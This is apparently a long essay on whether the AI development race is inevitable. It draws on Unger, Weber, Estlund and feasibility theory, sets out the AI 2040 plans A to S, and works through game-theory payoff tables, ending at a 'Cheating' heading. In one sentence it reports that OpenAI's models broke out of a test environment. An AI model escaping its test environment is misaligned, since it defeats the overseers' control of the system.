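Anderson admires the boldness of Unger's programme but doubts that social structures are as loose as Unger needs them to be. He complains that the idea of a formative context has vague boundaries and no ranking of its parts by importance. The inventory has the same defects, since a reader could add patent law, immigration rules and the habits of technology journalists and still not know which matters most.

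Anderson also finds a contradiction in Unger's argument. If frameworks are accidental combinations, rich countries should have ended up with very different ones, yet Unger describes these countries as much alike and stuck in the same cycle. Unger replies that they faced similar problems and that latecomers came under pressure to copy the leaders. Anderson thinks this reply is weak. It may be partly true, but in making it Unger concedes that strong common forces can produce similar results from different starting points.

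The objection matters for AI because American and Chinese developers both move fast despite working under different company law, courts and political systems. Some of the pressure may come from something they share, such as the commercial and military value of the technology. If so, reforming American company law would achieve less than the inventory suggests. A strategist can test whether a rule matters by looking at places where it is missing or weaker. If developers hurry just as much there, the rule probably isn't driving them.

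Even a successful change in the rules can disappoint. Unger thought constitutional checks and balances kept citizens passive, and he wanted to give a president and a parliament rival powers, with quick popular votes to settle their disputes. Anderson pointed out that France already had a similar system, yet between a third and a half of its voters stayed at home in the 1988 elections. Britain had few of the checks that Unger disliked, but Anderson did not think this had made it more democratic in Unger's sense.

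His most useful complaint is that Unger writes as if nobody would lose from his programme. Almost every rule in the inventory benefits somebody who will defend it. Developers gain from weak liability law, and small AI companies might fight an antitrust exemption that let their largest rivals meet in private. So for each rule, a strategist should also ask who would resist changing it and how much power they have.

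### Contingent does not mean accidental

Moyn (2024), in *Reconstructing Critical Legal Studies*, takes up the same problem in legal theory. Critical legal studies was a radical movement in American law schools, with Unger among its leaders. Its members agreed that law helps keep some people in power over others, but they disagreed about how tightly social and economic forces determine the law. Morton Horwitz explained early American private law largely by the needs of economic interests. Robert Gordon, influenced by Duncan Kennedy, stressed how often the law could have developed differently. Later historians went further, describing one legal outcome after another as an accident.

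Moyn replies that most of these outcomes were not accidents. If several results were possible, a historian needs a more specific explanation of why one of them won, since they need not have been equally likely. If an alternative failed because its supporters were weak, that reason may still apply. For example, if a bill to regulate AI fails because wealthy companies campaign against it, a strategist who blames bad luck will be too optimistic about the next bill.

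The legal scholar Susan Marks calls this opposite mistake "false contingency". Some Marxist legal theorists accuse the whole movement, Unger included, of making it. Moyn defends Unger, who repeatedly said that structures are powerful even though no higher law determines their form. Moyn thinks that, at worst, Unger gave too few specific examples of the pressures that hold structures in place. This defence is fair to Unger's stated view, but the missing examples are a serious gap for a planner, who has to know which pressures will resist a change. Moyn also warns that law more often follows social change than leads it. An antitrust exemption may therefore have to wait until voters or companies want one.

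An arrangement with an arbitrary origin can be very hard to change. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although driving on the right works just as well. No Swedish driver could safely have switched alone, so Parliament made everyone switch together after several years of preparation. After that, no driver had any reason to go back. AI developers that agreed to slow down would still be tempted to cheat, so their problem is harder than Sweden's, even if its origins are just as open to question.

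Goldstein raises a different limit, that people can know an institution could be different without knowing which alternative is better. Unger admitted in *False Necessity* that he could not guarantee adequate safeguards in the democracy he proposed. A strategist who finds that a rule can change must still weigh what the rule prevents against its drawbacks.

Unger's argument shows that the familiarity of the present rules is no evidence that they are the only possible ones, but it cannot prove that a workable alternative to the AI race exists. Anyone who asks other people to accept a danger because there is no alternative should explain how they looked for one. Suppose a developer asks its investors for a delay and Congress for an exemption, and gets neither. It may still release its model on schedule, but it can now give evidence for its claim that it had no better choice this year.

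## The strategists' defence: planning within what is feasible

Many strategists would say that a developer that releases its model on schedule after investors and Congress have refused to help has behaved responsibly. They think planners are responsible for what actually happens, which depends mostly on rivals the planners barely influence. A plan that works only if those rivals cooperate could leave everyone worse off when they don't.

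### Answering for results

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic version of this argument in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich in January 1919. He distinguished two ways of making political decisions. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction does what he believes is right and, if it ends badly, blames the world or other people's stupidity. Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the results he could have foreseen, even those caused by other people's failings. He allows for ordinary human weakness, because he has no right to assume that people are good.

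One of Weber's examples resembles a unilateral pause. After Germany's defeat in the First World War, some Germans published government documents that blamed their own country for the war, because they felt bound to tell the truth whatever the consequences. Weber thought that publishing one side's papers had obscured the truth, because it stirred up passions and invited misuse. He thought only a neutral investigation of every side could have done any good. He did not accept the defence that other governments ought to have opened their archives too.

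A strategist can say the same about a developer that stops alone and hopes to shame the others into following. If less careful companies then set the pace, the developer is partly responsible, because it could have foreseen this. Holden Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic's policy change relies partly on this argument.

But Weber's ethic also applies to a developer that keeps going. The developer has to answer for the foreseeable harm its models do, and "someone else would have built them" is a claim about results that may turn out to be false. Weber also didn't think that responsible politicians attempt only what already looks possible. He was moved by the mature person who feels the weight of the consequences and still, at some point, refuses to go further. Strategists who quote him against every lone pause leave out the end of his lecture, where he said that people would never have achieved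 the possible without reaching again and again for the impossible.

### When one condition of the ideal fails

Economists have a more exact version of the worry about plans that depend on cooperation that doesn't exist. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general theory of second best. The encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* explains that when something, such as a monopoly, prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for the best outcome, it is generally no longer best to meet the other conditions, even if they can still be met.

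An invented example shows how this can happen. A chemical costs £2 a tonne to make, and each tonne does £6 of damage to a river. Nobody buys it at £12 a tonne, and buyers take one more tonne for every pound the price falls below that. The best outcome requires that producers compete and that they pay for the damage. The table gives the net benefit to everyone, which is what the chemical is worth to its buyers minus the production cost and the damage. For an output of Q tonnes, this is 4Q − Q²/2 pounds.

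| | One producer | Many competing producers |
|---|---|---|
| Producers pay for the damage | 2 tonnes, benefit of £6 | 4 tonnes, benefit of £8 |
| Producers do not pay | 5 tonnes, benefit of £7.50 | 10 tonnes, loss of £10 |

Suppose a single producer pays nothing for the damage it causes. Breaking up the monopoly turns a benefit of £7.50 into a loss of £10, because competition lowers the price and doubles the output of something harmful. Making the monopolist pay for the damage also makes things worse, though only slightly, because it was already producing little and now produces too little. Only the two reforms together improve on the starting point, so a government that can manage just one would do better to leave the market alone.

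Openness about AI research may work in the same way. If developers had agreed to slow down and could check on one another, publishing their training methods would help outsiders notice dangerous practices. Without an agreement, publishing the same methods would help rivals catch up, leaving a careful developer less time to work on safety before a rival overtook it.

The theory does not support a general preference for leaving things as they are. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that it shows little about whether we should usually try to get close to an ideal. It applies when the parts of the ideal interact, so that the value of one depends on the amount of another. Some safety measures barely interact with what rivals do. A developer that stops its model from helping people make poisons does some good whether or not other companies slow down. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's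 Third-Best Theory*, takes the lesson to be that the effect of any one policy change varies with its context. The theory shows only that a lone pause could do harm, so a strategist who says it would do harm has to explain how and estimate how much.

A plan is also less likely to work the more conditions it depends on. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends, and objects that the whole plan fails if any one of them does. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, there would be only a 43 percent chance that all eight held. This is a good reason for strategists to assume that rivals will keep going, because a plan that relied on rivals slowing down too would have a ninth condition to meet.

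### A plan for each level of political will

Strategists can write one plan for a world with very little cooperation and others for worlds with more. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted plans labelled A to D by how much political will each would need.

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, uses similar labels. It describes how the world might delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything as well as faster and cheaper. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, but considers it plausible enough to aim for. *AI 2040* also sketches four alternatives. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Lawfare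 in August 2026 that the five plans are ordered by speed. Sorting them by whose consent they need gives nearly the same order.

| Plan | What happens | Who has to be willing |
|---|---|---|
| D | American companies race to superintelligence as fast as they can | Nobody who isn't already |
| C | They slow down by a few months but stay ahead of China | The US government, or the leading companies |
| B | The United States also slows China against its will, through strict export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | A US government ready to risk a conflict |
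| A | The United States and China slow down together and check on each other | Both governments |
| S | Governments shut down the development of more advanced AI | Both governments, at a higher cost and probably for longer |

Plan C shows how a strategist can use competition as a planning constraint. Kokotajlo estimates that the US leads China by about six months. If there is no deal and staying ahead is essential, the companies can use only part of that lead for safety work. Plan A removes this limit because neither country would need a lead to protect itself. So someone can work on Plan C without believing the race is permanent.

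Estimates of each plan's chances also change. In the same interview the host, Kevin Frazier, noted that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut the one for Plan D from 30 to 20 percent. He made these changes after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July. The numbers are personal judgements and the changes are small, but someone who believed the race could not be changed would have had no reason to revise them.

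Strategists who argue this way compare a plan with what would otherwise happen, rather than with safety. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone and is far from endorsing the plan, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

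The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected other reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Greenblatt writes there that the plan "isn't likely to happen" but is worth pushing for, partly because incomplete or badly executed versions would still help. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he wouldn't call it hopeless, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to switch to Plan S. He thinks a plan suited to moderate political will could help create more of it.

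In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh gives conditions for a pause rather than the odds of one. He argues that developers could pause if one of them were far ahead or if several could make strong commitments to one another, and that cheating in secret would also have to be difficult. These conditions do not hold now, but readers can see which of them people might bring about.

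Such qualifications are easily lost. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised *AI 2040* as saying that people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down. Yet a co-author, replying to a comment on AI Futures Project's announcement, called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Mowshowitz says *AI 2040* did not recommend Plan S because its authors thought a shutdown agreement would be unstable and hard to get support for. A reader of the Axios summary could mistake these political judgements for a claim that superintelligence can't be prevented.

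### What makes an outcome feasible

Philosophers have tried to define the difference between an unlikely outcome and an infeasible one. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), start from the idea that an outcome is feasible if we could bring it about, and then distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints come from logic, physics or biology and rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, which come from economics, institutions or culture, make an outcome harder to reach, but they vary from place to place and people can change them.

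This gives two tests. The first, which has a yes-or-no answer, is whether bringing about the outcome would break a hard constraint. If it would not, the second test is how likely the people concerned are to succeed if they try, given the soft constraints. Feasibility in this second sense comes in degrees, so one plan can be more feasible than another even when both are difficult.

A developer cannot test its model in every possible conversation, because there are far too many for any computer to run. Every plan has to respect that hard constraint. Competitive pressure is a soft constraint, since it comes from prices, laws, investors' demands and mistrust between governments, but it can still ruin a company that ignores it.

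The words "if they try" distinguish what people are unlikely to do from what is infeasible for them. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, describe a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed on Saturday instead of watching his daughter's hockey game. Nothing prevents him from going, and it would not be very hard, so his going is improbable but feasible. By contrast, someone with no medical training who tried to perform brain surgery would almost certainly fail. So they define feasibility as a reasonable chance of success given an attempt.

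The difference shows a planner where to put effort. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that four companies will seriously try to agree on a three-month delay, and a 60 percent chance that they will succeed if they try. If they cannot succeed without trying, the chance of a delay is 6 percent. Suppose also that there is a 60 percent chance that governments will try to detect every secret training run, and a 10 percent chance that they can do it. Their chance of success is also 6 percent. The delay needs somebody to persuade the companies to try, while detection needs better instruments.

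Kokotajlo's 18 percent for Plan A is a forecast of whether the plan will happen, so it combines both parts. The separate evidence about what would follow from a serious attempt is somewhat more encouraging. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. Equipment for checking them would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new centre. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the technology would take one or two years to get ready. These figures come from people who worked on the plan, including a blogger who helped to write it, so outside engineers should check them. But someone who objects only that the two governments would never agree is not disputing any of these figures.

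A plan's low odds of success can also mislead people about its quality. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote that his first reaction to Plan A was that too many improbable things had to go right. He had taken this to mean that the plan was unrealistic, but it could equally mean that the problem is very hard and Plan A is the best plan so far. Which is right depends on how Plan A compares with the alternatives.

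Defining feasibility by what happens if people try overlooks the fact that some people cannot bring themselves to try, which Southwood and Gilabert (2016) call the problem of volitional incapacity. For example, some officials might distrust China so deeply that they could never make themselves open talks, even though the talks would go well. Under this definition a deal is feasible, yet nobody can get it started. A planner can largely avoid the problem by estimating both the chance that people will try and the chance that they will succeed if they do, and by saying what would count as trying.

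People sometimes make an outcome infeasible by their own choices. Brennan and Southwood discuss Adams, who promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to a cinema 65 minutes away because he wants to see the film. From then on he cannot keep his promise. If people are obliged to do only what is feasible, Adams seems to have escaped his obligation by making it impossible to fulfil.

Brennan and Southwood reply that what someone ought to do now is a separate question from how he and others should regard what he does. If you carelessly miss the only flight to a friend's wedding in New Zealand, you ought to telephone and apologise, but you still ought not to have missed the flight. Similarly, an AI company might sign so many contracts with fixed delivery dates that a six-month delay would ruin it. Its safety staff would then be right to plan for a shorter delay. But the directors who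 signed the contracts could not point to that constraint as proof that they had done nothing wrong.

### "They will not" and "they cannot"

The political philosopher David Estlund thinks people use feasibility as an excuse far too often. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) accepts that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do, but he objects when people move from "society will not do this" to "society cannot do this" without an argument. To illustrate the difference, he says that he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture but is not going to.

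Estlund then considers a man named Bill, who dumps his rubbish instead of taking it to the kerb. Bill has no phobia or illness, but pleads that he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Estlund thinks this plea is silly and would be no better if the whole human race made it. An AI executive who says that nobody in his position would give up a lead is likewise excusing himself on the grounds that others would do the same.

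Bill's case is easier than the executive's in one respect, because taking out the rubbish does some good whatever the neighbours do, whereas a pause may achieve little or even backfire if rivals carry on. Another of Estlund's examples is closer to the executive's case. A patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. An operation without stitches would make the death agonising. Each doctor is going golfing whatever the other does. Slice should not cut, because nobody will stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch. Neither seems to be breaking a duty, yet something has gone morally wrong.

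Estlund concludes that some moral requirements apply to a combination of actions without being any one person's obligation. It ought to be the case that Slice cuts and Patch stitches, and if either does his part, the other must do his. Two AI developers could be in this position. Each might be right that stopping alone would do no good, and it could still be wrong that both continue.

The example also shows when the excuse is dishonest. Slice would go golfing even if Patch were waiting in the operating theatre, so Patch's absence is not his real reason. Similarly, a developer that would press on even if its rivals stopped cannot honestly blame them for its speed. A developer that does blame its rivals could show it is sincere by publicly promising to stop if they do.

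Estlund's argument threatens strategists less than it may appear to. He says he is defending principles of justice, not practical proposals, and that practical proposals can take account of how people are likely to behave. He also allows for duties that take somebody's wrongdoing as given. In his example, Professor Procrastinate ought to agree to write a book review and then write it, but if he is never going to write it, he probably ought to decline. A strategist who plans around rivals' recklessness is making the same kind of concession.

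The professor has a duty to decline only because he would not write the review if he accepted. Similarly, a plan that takes it as given that rivals will keep going is no longer justified if they become willing to stop. The strategist should therefore say what would count as a sign of that willingness and keep looking for it.

### Stating a constraint so that others can check it

The strategists' defence succeeds if they treat competition as a condition they have examined, and fails if the word "competition" merely ends the discussion. To tell which they have done, a reader can check whether the plan answers four questions:

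1. Is the constraint hard or soft? If it is soft, what would change it?
2. For whom is it a constraint? A company may have to accept a law that a legislature can repeal.
3. Over what period does it hold?
4. What is the evidence, and what new evidence would lead the planner to drop it?

The second question explains why *AI 2040* assumes, as Astral Codex Ten openly says, that the United States chooses wisely while China and everyone else act in their own interests. That assumption is reasonable in advice to the US government, which can decide whether to take the advice. It would be reckless in a company's plan for next spring, because the company cannot decide on the government's behalf.

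Astral Codex Ten also gives a good example of a constraint that passes. The plan calls for solving the main safety problems within a decade or two, because a deal between the United States and China might not last much longer. The post points to American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons, which held for a few decades and expired in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. It estimates that a country could hide about 1.5 percent of its AI chips and might need more than ten years to build something dangerous with them. It adds that better chips and methods will eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary university equipment. Two lapsed agreements are a small sample, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. But because the post explains its estimate, a reader can cite more durable treaties to argue for a longer period.

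A planner can fail by presenting a soft constraint as a hard one. In his Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo describes Americans with hawkish views on China who say that the United States can't regulate AI at home until China is sure to do the same. Congress can pass a law whatever China does, so "can't" must mean that the law's drawbacks would be too great. As stated, the claim includes no estimate of those drawbacks, no time period and no evidence.

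*AI 2040* partly made the same mistake. In the scenario, Congress passes some modest transparency laws, but nothing major changes until the deal with China. Kokotajlo now regrets this. He thinks strong American rules would make a deal more likely and might be easier to get, because many Americans want them regardless of China. Rodriguez and Cox also report that Chinese developers largely build on American progress and would slow down if it did. These reasons need checking too. If Chinese models kept improving at the same pace after American companies slowed down, the hawks would have a stronger case.

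The opposite failure is to ignore a real constraint. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that limiting computing power would not be enough, because researchers might discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. He proposed making it a crime to spread advanced AI research, and keeping Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones at all times. He admitted that there was not yet enough political will for this, but he gave no reason to expect the arrangement to survive the kind of discovery he feared.

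Another commenter asked what would stop each government from running such a method in secret on a few machines once inspectors from both countries had seen it. The first commenter replied that a method known only to two governments would still be better than one known to everybody, and that any delay gave humanity more time for some miracle, though he could not guess what. He may be right that delay is valuable, but he did not explain why the deal would hold. The questioner had suggested one possible reason, which is that both governments might be too afraid of losing control to run the method even if they could do so undetected. That would take much more fear than signing an agreement with inspections, and a planner who relied on it would need evidence that both governments felt it.

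## Competition as a fixed input or a variable: a worked example

How much fear it would take depends on what each side expects from winning, from coming second and from a disaster. Game theorists assign each outcome a payoff, a number for how good it is for a player. The example below is invented and small enough to check by hand. In it, two developers who both say "we are in a race" can face very different choices, and a planner who treats the rival's racing as a fixed input may miss the difference.

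### Two developers, four outcomes

Two developers each decide whether to race or to halt, without knowing the other's choice. Winning safely is worth 100, and losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 20. If both halt, each gets 50. A disaster leaves both with 0. The probability of disaster is p if both race and q if only one does.

Two racers are equally likely to win, so if they avoid disaster, each can expect the average of 100 and 20, which is 60. A joint race is therefore worth 60(1 − p) to each of them. A developer that races alone gets 100(1 − q), and the one that halted gets 20(1 − q). The table gives one developer's payoffs at three levels of danger.

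| | Moderate risk (p = 30%, q = 20%) | High risk (p = 60%, q = 55%) | Extreme risk (p = 90%, q = 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| I race alone | 80 | 45 | 40 |
| Both race | 42 | 24 | 6 |
| My rival races alone | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Kind of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Halting is always best |

At moderate risk, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival halts, a developer gets 80 by racing and 50 by halting. If its rival races, it gets 42 by racing and 16 by halting. So both race and get 42 each, although each would get 50 if both halted.

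At high risk, racing alone yields only 45, so neither developer wants to race if its rival has halted. But if the rival races, halting yields 9 and racing yields 24. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. A hunter who doubts his companion goes after a rabbit instead. The game has two equilibria, where neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. In one both halt, and in the other both race.

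If a developer thinks its rival will halt with probability t, its expected payoff is 50t + 9(1 − t) from halting and 45t + 24(1 − t) from racing. Halting is better only when t is above 75 percent. Two developers who both prefer a joint halt will therefore race if each is only 70 percent sure the other will halt.

When the risk is extreme, halting yields 50 and racing 40 if the rival halts, while halting yields 8 and racing 6 if the rival races. Halting is better either way, so two developers who accurately understand the danger would both halt without a treaty.

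Now suppose a planner assumes the rival will race. He then compares only two outcomes, racing too and halting alone. Racing scores higher at both moderate risk (42 to 16) and high risk (24 to 9), so he recommends racing in both games. He misses that at high risk the rival would also prefer to stop.

Changing p and q can change the game. If p is below one in six and q is no higher, a joint race is worth more to each developer than a joint halt, and neither has any reason to sign a deal. If p is 80 percent and q is 20 percent, each wants to race if the other halts (80 against 50) and to halt if the other races (16 against 12). In this game, called chicken, a developer gains by convincing its rival that it will never stop, so there is reason to be suspicious when a developer says it has no choice.

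### Where a planner's effort pays

Suppose a safety organisation has one team, which could either do technical work that lowers p by one percentage point or try to bring about a joint halt. If both developers are racing, the technical work adds 0.6 to each one's expected payoff. A joint halt adds 8 at moderate risk (50 − 42) and 26 at high risk (50 − 24). Seeking a halt is therefore the better use of the team if its chance of success is above 7.5 percent at moderate risk (0.6 ÷ 8) or 2.3 percent at high risk (0.6 ÷ 26).

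A planner who puts the chance at 5 percent should therefore choose the technical work at moderate risk and the halt at high risk. A planner who puts it at zero will choose the technical work whether a halt would be worth 8, 26 or 1,000, and so has no reason to find out whether the true chance is nearer 1 percent or 10 percent.

The calculation doesn't always favour seeking a halt. If the team could lower p by five points, the technical work would add 3, and the thresholds would rise to 37.5 and 11.5 percent. The team should also count only the amount by which it raises the chance of a halt. If governments have a 10 percent chance of agreeing without the team and an 11 percent chance with it, the team adds one percentage point. At high risk, that is worth 1 percent of 26, or 0.26, which is less than the technical work would add. All these figures assume that a failed attempt does no harm.

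Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes people who assumed a value close to zero. In her experience, people worried about AI would spend years trying to design a safe superintelligence, knowing how hard that was, but dismiss slowing AI down because it required coordinating many people. She objects to this double standard. She also suspects that people tend to treat any limited effect as no effect, and so count a temporary delay as no delay.

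Her evidence that restraint is possible includes human cloning and the genetic modification of people. She thinks both would make countries more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued either, and she knows of no explicit agreement to hold back. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because AI companies have customers and investors to satisfy, whereas no large industry depended on cloning when countries held back. But it is enough to show that a planner who enters zero should give readers a reason.

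### Grace's three races

Grace's main argument is that AI is not clearly an arms race in the game theorist's sense. She starts from a simple arms race in which building weapons costs 1 and whoever has more weapons takes 10 from the other. In her "suicide race", everything is destroyed if either player builds, so each loses 10, plus whatever it spent on building. Her "safety-or-suicide race" is between these two, with a 50 percent chance of destruction if either player builds. The payoffs below follow from her rules.

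| | Arms race | Safety-or-suicide race | Suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I build alone | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| My rival builds alone | −10 | −10 | −10 |

In the arms race, each player should build whatever the other does. In the suicide race, neither should ever build. In between, each should copy the other, as in the high-risk case above. With these payoffs, the arms race lasts until the chance of destruction reaches 45 percent, and the suicide race begins at 90 percent. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and she notes that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as bearing the cost of building AI. Treating destruction as worse would lower the first threshold. The second would stay at 90 percent, because once one player builds, both face the same chance of destruction whether or not the other builds too.

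The speed of AI companies is evidence about their beliefs but only weak evidence about their real payoffs, so the fact that they are plainly racing doesn't refute the theory. Grace makes this point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* by imagining chess champions who play hard against one another at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their effort shows what they think will win, but they could be wrong.

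Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one version, a rival puts everything into speed, and AI that nobody has aligned has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the other player moves all its effort from speed to safety, its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to zero, and its safety work helps the rival only half as much as it would have helped the player itself. In the model, this player does best by going as slowly as possible, though many people would say it should race. Getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the chance of winning it gives up.

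That result depends on a rival's safe victory being nearly as good as one's own. In the two-developer example, a rival's safe victory is worth only 20, so no amount of shared safety work could make halting alone worth more than that. Racing is worth 42 at moderate risk and 24 at high risk. A planner deciding whether a lone developer should stop therefore has to say how bad it would be for this particular rival to win.

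The answer may also differ between a developer and everyone else. Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it matters to the companies' researchers and investors. Suppose the public gets 60 from a safe victory by either company. At moderate risk, the public's payoff is 48 if one company races and 42 if both do, because the second adds only danger. Yet the second company raises its own payoff from 16 to 42 by joining, so "we have to race" can be true for the company even though its racing leaves the public worse off.

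### How bad does a disaster have to be?

In the two-developer example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game only when a developer racing alone faces a risk of disaster above 50 percent. That is far above most estimates of the real risk. The threshold is so high because the example puts the payoff for disaster, at 0, only as far below the payoff for a joint halt as the payoff for winning is above it.

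*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, gives a general rule. If W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from disaster, both measured relative to the joint halt, the game becomes a stag hunt when the risk of disaster is greater than W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 10 percent is enough. In the two-developer example, this ratio would mean changing the payoff for disaster from 0 to −400. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

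*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the risk is the same whether one side races or both do, so neither side gains by halting alone unless disaster is certain. In the comments, its author accepts that this conclusion changes if the loser's AI can also cause the disaster. A second racer then adds danger, and at high enough risks each side should halt regardless of what the other does.

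*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, reaches a similar conclusion about states. In their example, a state is 90 percent confident of controlling superintelligence, and the remaining 10 percent is enough to make the race a trust dilemma. They also argue that the danger grows with the prize. States have a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and such a powerful technology would also bring the greatest risks of war and of losing control. If they are right, a planner can't raise the payoff for winning without also raising the risk of disaster.

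In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by changing three payoffs. They start with payoffs that reflect the view they oppose: 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for being left behind. They cut the joint race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring lasting dominance. They raise joint restraint to 5 because countries that cooperate can make AI safer and lower the risk of war.

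As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, only the order of these numbers matters. The final step is the weakest, because it relies on the benefits of successful cooperation, and critics doubt that cooperation would succeed. But the conclusion could hold without that step. They first lower the payoff only for a joint race, although a lone racer can lose control of its AI too. If they had also lowered the payoff for racing alone for this reason, it would have fallen below 3, and the game would already have been a stag hunt.

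### A model of when a moratorium pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how costly a disaster must be before states would choose to stop for selfish reasons. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both. If a paused state wins, there is none. Racing improves a state's odds of winning against a paused rival. The model has four main quantities:

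- C is the cost of catastrophe, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- L is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, which is one half when they are level.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A high σ makes the result of the race harder to predict.

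Here r is the 15 percent risk and B is r/σ, which measures how much racing improves a state's odds. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause when C is at least W(1 − e^−B)L/r − 1. If its rival races, the state does better to pause when C is at least (1 − r)W(e^B − 1)L/r − 1. For two level states, the values Roussel and colleagues use for their charts give these thresholds.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
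|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues name three worlds according to the value of C. When C is below both thresholds, the two states race (Preemption). When C is between the thresholds, the states are in an assurance game (Trust). When C is above both, each state pauses without needing any promise from the other (Safe Harmony). In the top row, a government is already in Trust if it thinks losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good.

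The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both states made the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. It has so little to gain by racing that it pauses at any value of C. The state behind sees its only opening and races unless C is above about 3.9. A planner for the leading state would be right to pause here and to expect the rival to keep racing.

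Roussel and colleagues make pausing look better than it may be. In their model, a state that pauses can still win, and its AI is then perfectly safe, whereas a real pause might end with the main safety problems unsolved. They also argue that the world is moving towards a moratorium because people increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Polls measure public fear, but C in the model should be the value that governments act on. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which made winning the race its aim, is evidence against a move towards a moratorium.

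Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have continued to use the prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a single round between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, yet both countries end up sabotaging each other. That result follows if the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, but anyone who thinks disaster is likely or severe enough will reject those payoffs. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* is broader than the title suggests. According to Roussel and colleagues, it includes the returns states earn along the way and their beliefs about costs and timing.

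The two-developer example has only one decision, so it omits those earlier returns. A real developer makes many smaller decisions, and most new models earn money without causing a disaster. The developer could agree that the last step is too dangerous and still have a good reason to take the next one.

### When the players disagree about the risk

All these results depend on the risk of disaster, which nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on expert surveys, but it is a judgement, and they acknowledge that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. If we put 5 percent into the top row of their table, the threshold for pausing alongside a paused rival rises from 1.6 to 2.9. The threshold for pausing alone falls from 8.9 to 5.2, because in their model a state that gives up less safety also gains less speed.

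The two developers may also disagree about the risk. Suppose the first believes it is high and the second believes it is moderate. The second will race whatever the first does. The first would have halted if it could trust its rival to do the same, but it knows the second will race and races too because 24 is better than 9. A promise from the first to halt would change nothing. Evidence that convinced the second that the risk was high could make promises useful.

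A successful pause can undermine itself in a similar way. Suppose two developers halt when risk is high and use the time for safety research, which lowers q from 55 to 45 percent. Racing while the other halts is now worth 55, more than the 50 from a joint halt, so each developer has a reason to break the agreement that made AI safer. A pause will therefore probably need stronger enforcement later than at the start.

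### Cheating

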